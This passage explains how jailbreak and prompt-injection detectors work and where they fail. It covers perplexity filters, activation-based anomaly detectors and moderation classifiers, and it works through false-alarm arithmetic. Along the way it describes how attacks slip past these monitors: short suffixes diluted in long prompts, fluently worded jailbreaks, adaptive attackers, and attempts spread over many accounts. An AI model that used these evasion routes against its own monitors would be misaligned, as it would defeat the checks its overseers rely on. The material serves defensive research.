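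VoteAlign's results come from attacks that target only CLIP, so they don't show what an attacker who knows about the detector could do. Earlier detectors that read a classifier's inner layers also caught nearly all simple attacks, but attackers who knew about those detectors evaded them.

### Perplexity filters

The direct counterpart of PixelDefend's detector for text is the perplexity filter. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, just as PixelCNN does for colour values. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, define the perplexity of a text with t tokens as

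PPL(x) = exp(−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is the same quantity as bits per dimension, but on an exponential scale, so PixelCNN's average of 3.0 bits per colour value corresponds to a perplexity of 2³, or 8.

Interest in these filters grew in 2023, when Zou and colleagues published an automated attack that adds a suffix to a harmful request. The suffixes usually look like gibberish, so they have very high perplexity. Jain and colleagues tested a filter with five open language models, and at most 1% of the attacks got past it. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any harmful request without a suffix, so all of those requests passed. The filter detects the suffix regardless of what the request says, so the model still has to refuse the harmful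 request itself.

Averaging over a whole prompt can hide a short suffix. Suppose 20 tokens of gibberish have a perplexity of 10,000 and the rest of the prompt has a perplexity of 30. If the rest is 20 tokens long, the overall perplexity is about 550. If it is 180 tokens long, the overall perplexity is only about 54, which is unremarkable. Jain and colleagues also tried a version that checks the text in blocks of ten tokens. It caught every attack in the basic test, but it flagged 8.9% of ordinary prompts, compared with 6.3% for the simple filter.

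Alon and Kamfonas measured the perplexity of prompts with GPT-2, an older language model, and nearly 90% of their attack prompts scored above 1,000. But some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, especially short phrases with code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. Because many of these harmless prompts were much shorter than the attacks, they trained a classifier on perplexity and length together. On test data, it caught 355 suffix attacks and missed 4. It also missed all 23 jailbreaks that people had written by hand.

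Those 23 prompts were ordinary prose. A fluent text has low perplexity whatever it asks for, because perplexity measures how predictable the wording is. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives a neat example with GPT-2:

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 137 |
| This film is bad | 237 |
| This film is goodd | 1,045 |

Reversing the meaning adds less than one bit per token to the model's negative log-likelihood, while a harmless typo adds almost three. PixelCNN showed the same weakness when given random noise.

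Automated attacks can be fluent too, although the suffix attack lost most of its effect when Jain and colleagues tried to make it produce low-perplexity text. They thought this might be because text is much harder to optimise than pixels, and left open whether better methods would succeed. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes that many jailbreaking methods now enforce fluency, which perplexity filters have in effect made a requirement for attackers. It also warns that perplexities from different language models are not comparable, so a defender who changes the model has to reset the threshold.

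Google DeepMind had similar results with Gemini. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks in which someone hides instructions in an email or document that the model later reads for its user. On one version of Gemini, a perplexity filter caught 75% of gibberish attacks without flagging any of the ordinary test emails, but it did poorly against attacks written as readable text.

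### Detecting unusual activations

A defender can examine the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while reading a prompt, instead of scoring the prompt's wording. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) compared vision-language models' activations for harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and successful jailbreaks. In all three models tested, the activations for each kind of input formed a clearly separate group. The activations therefore contain information about a jailbreak even when the model does not refuse it.

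An anomaly detector learns what activations look like for harmless inputs and flags anything too different. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it. It usually rebuilds unfamiliar inputs badly, so a large error suggests an anomaly. The autoencoder was trained on only 320 safe inputs. The full method also uses examples of plainly harmful requests, but no jailbreaks, so it isn't tied to known attacks. *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (ICLR 2026) applies the same principle to prompt embeddings, modelling harmless prompts in a curved space and treating harmful ones as outliers.

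A harmful-content classifier learns from labelled examples of what it should catch. *From “Sure” to “Sorry”*, also from ICLR 2026, builds a detector from individual units in a network whose activity is linked to known jailbreaks. Such a detector is less likely to flag a harmless request on an unusual topic, but it may miss an attack that works in a new way.

The two approaches therefore make different mistakes. An anomaly detector is likely to flag a harmless question about medieval Icelandic law written in a mixture of two languages, because it may be unlike anything in the defender's normal data. The detector could easily miss a politely worded request for help with fraud, which may look like thousands of ordinary business emails. A good classifier of harmful content should get both right.

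Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* that detectors trained only on harmless inputs tend to mistake unfamiliar harmless inputs for malicious ones. They instead use examples of both to learn a projection of the activations that separates the two groups as widely as possible, then score each new input by comparing how close it is to each group. An unusual question may be far from both groups but still closer to the harmless one. They report better results than earlier methods on types of attack missing from the training data.

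As with likelihood ratios for images, the price is that the defender has to decide in advance roughly what malicious inputs look like.

Detectors trained on labelled examples can also raise many false alarms. Shi and colleagues used ShieldGemma, a model for moderating unsafe content, to look for hidden instructions. It caught between 47% and 98% of attacks, depending on the attack and the version of Gemini, but it also flagged many emails that contained no attack. These harmless emails were spam, and the researchers suspected that ShieldGemma was reacting to the kind of content it had learned to moderate. They recommended training a classifier for this specific task. All these types of monitor can fail against attackers who adapt to them, so a detection rate on a fixed set of attacks is not enough to judge them.

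### How many alarms are real?

Attacks are rare in most systems, which makes the false-positive rate more important than the detection rate. Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 95% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector will catch 95 attacks and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only 0.9% of its alarms will be real. If the false-positive rate were 0.01%, the detector would raise about 100 false alarms, and about half of all its alarms would be real.

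In general, if a share π of inputs are attacks, T is the detection rate and F is the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

For half the alarms to be real, F must be about as small as π. The next table applies this formula to published detectors, again with 100 attacks in a million inputs. It assumes that attackers don't know about the detector and that normal inputs resemble those in each test.

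| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity in blocks of ten tokens (Jain and colleagues) | 100 | 88,700 | 0.1% |
| Response profiles (Vashagh and Razavi-Far) | 93 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| GeoDetect variant (Wan and Yang) | 22 | 960 | 2% |
| VoteAlign (Wan and Yang) | 100 | 270 | 27% |

Very low false-positive rates also take a lot of data to establish. If a detector raises no false alarms on n normal inputs, one can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/n. To support a claim of 0.01%, a tester needs about 30,000 normal inputs with no false alarms. VoteAlign raised no false alarms on 2,000 satellite pictures, which is consistent with a rate of up to about 0.15%, or 1,500 false alarms per million normal inputs.

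### What to do with an alarm

A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would work poorly in a system that refuses every flagged input, but it can still be useful if the system responds to flagged inputs in a less disruptive way. Jain and colleagues considered dropping one in ten ordinary requests untenable, but suggested passing suspicious prompts to other defences or using them to find malicious users.

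Sending flagged inputs to a slower, more careful check can greatly reduce false alarms. Having people review each of the 10,094 alarms above for 30 seconds would take 84 hours. If a second automatic check also caught 95% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of normal inputs, independently of the first, it would leave about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones. In practice, the improvement will be smaller because the same odd inputs will often cause errors in both checks. It helps if the second check uses entirely different information.

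Shi and colleagues tested a check of this sort. It judges only whether the model's next action makes sense given what the user asked for, without seeing the untrusted email or document. For example, it should flag a model that tries to send an email when the user asked for a summary of one. This was the strongest defence in their comparison, even against attacks adapted to it. It works less well when the attacker's goal resembles the user's, such as forwarding emails to a different address.

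An operator who logs alarms can spot attackers who have to experiment on the live system. If each attempt has a 5% chance of going unnoticed, an attacker needs 20 attempts on average and sets off about 19 alarms first. An ordinary user who sends 20 prompts to a detector with a 1% false-positive rate sets off 0.2 alarms on average. The operator can easily tell these accounts apart, even though a single alarm is weak evidence of an attack. But logging doesn't help against someone who can prepare the attack on a copy of the system or who spreads the attempts over many accounts.

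A detector may also be useful because it makes attacks require more computation. Jain and colleagues propose judging text defences by how much computation they force an attacker to use, since the suffix attack needed 100,000 to a million times as much as typical attacks on images. Athalye and colleagues had rejected such reasoning for image defences. It is more reasonable when an attack costs a lot of money, though better attack methods can quickly reduce that cost.

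Running a detector often takes little compute in comparison. Language models compute token probabilities anyway, so a perplexity filter can add almost no extra work. VoteAlign adds 2.6 milliseconds per image. The response-profile detector takes about 29 milliseconds per image, five times as long as a simple confidence check, because it runs the image model on four versions of each picture.

### Do most systems need this protection?

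Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies don't need robust models. They compare the cost of errors with and without robustness. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model does as well on attacked inputs as on clean ones. If all errors cost the same, robustness pays only when

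z < pA

If the non-robust model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. If there are only 100 attacks in a million inputs, the robust model's accuracy can be only about a hundredth of a percentage point lower than the non-robust model's.

Current robust models lose far more accuracy than that. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison loses about six percentage points on clean images. If 100 in every million inputs were attacks, and allowing for the attacks that still succeed against this classifier, a successful attack would have to do nearly 800 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake for the robust model to be worthwhile. This calculation leaves out training, which Raff and colleagues estimate takes 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount of computation.

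The same reasoning sets a lower bar for detectors. The detector with a 1% false-positive rate raises 105 false alarms for each attack it catches, so it is worth using if stopping one attack matters more than dealing with 105 false alarms. At a rate of 0.01%, stopping an attack need only matter about as much as dealing with one false alarm. Whether a detector is worth using therefore depends on what happens after an alarm, since a brief extra check does much less harm than losing a customer.

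Raff and colleagues also doubt that most attackers would bother with adversarial examples. Someone who could secretly alter a hospital scan could usually change the patient's record instead, which is easier. In China, fraudsters obtained $77 million by getting past a tax office's face recognition with stolen photographs and deepfakes. Raff and colleagues would have preferred fingerprints or registration in person to a more robust face recogniser. They also recommend making users sign up before they can query a model, retraining it regularly so that prepared attacks go out of date, and checking a random sample of its predictions by hand. These checks give the operator the estimate of p that the calculation depends on.

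Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models other businesses build into their own products. These companies include the developers of widely used language and vision-language models, where one working attack may succeed in thousands of applications. The risk also grows when attackers can study a copy of the model on their own computers. Researchers got past the antivirus product Cylance after reverse engineering the copy it installs on customers' computers, and Raff and colleagues see robust machine learning as one of the few workable answers in that case.

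p can also change. Raff and colleagues expect that as companies close off easier ways in, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest option left, and they advise companies to plan for robustness in the long term.
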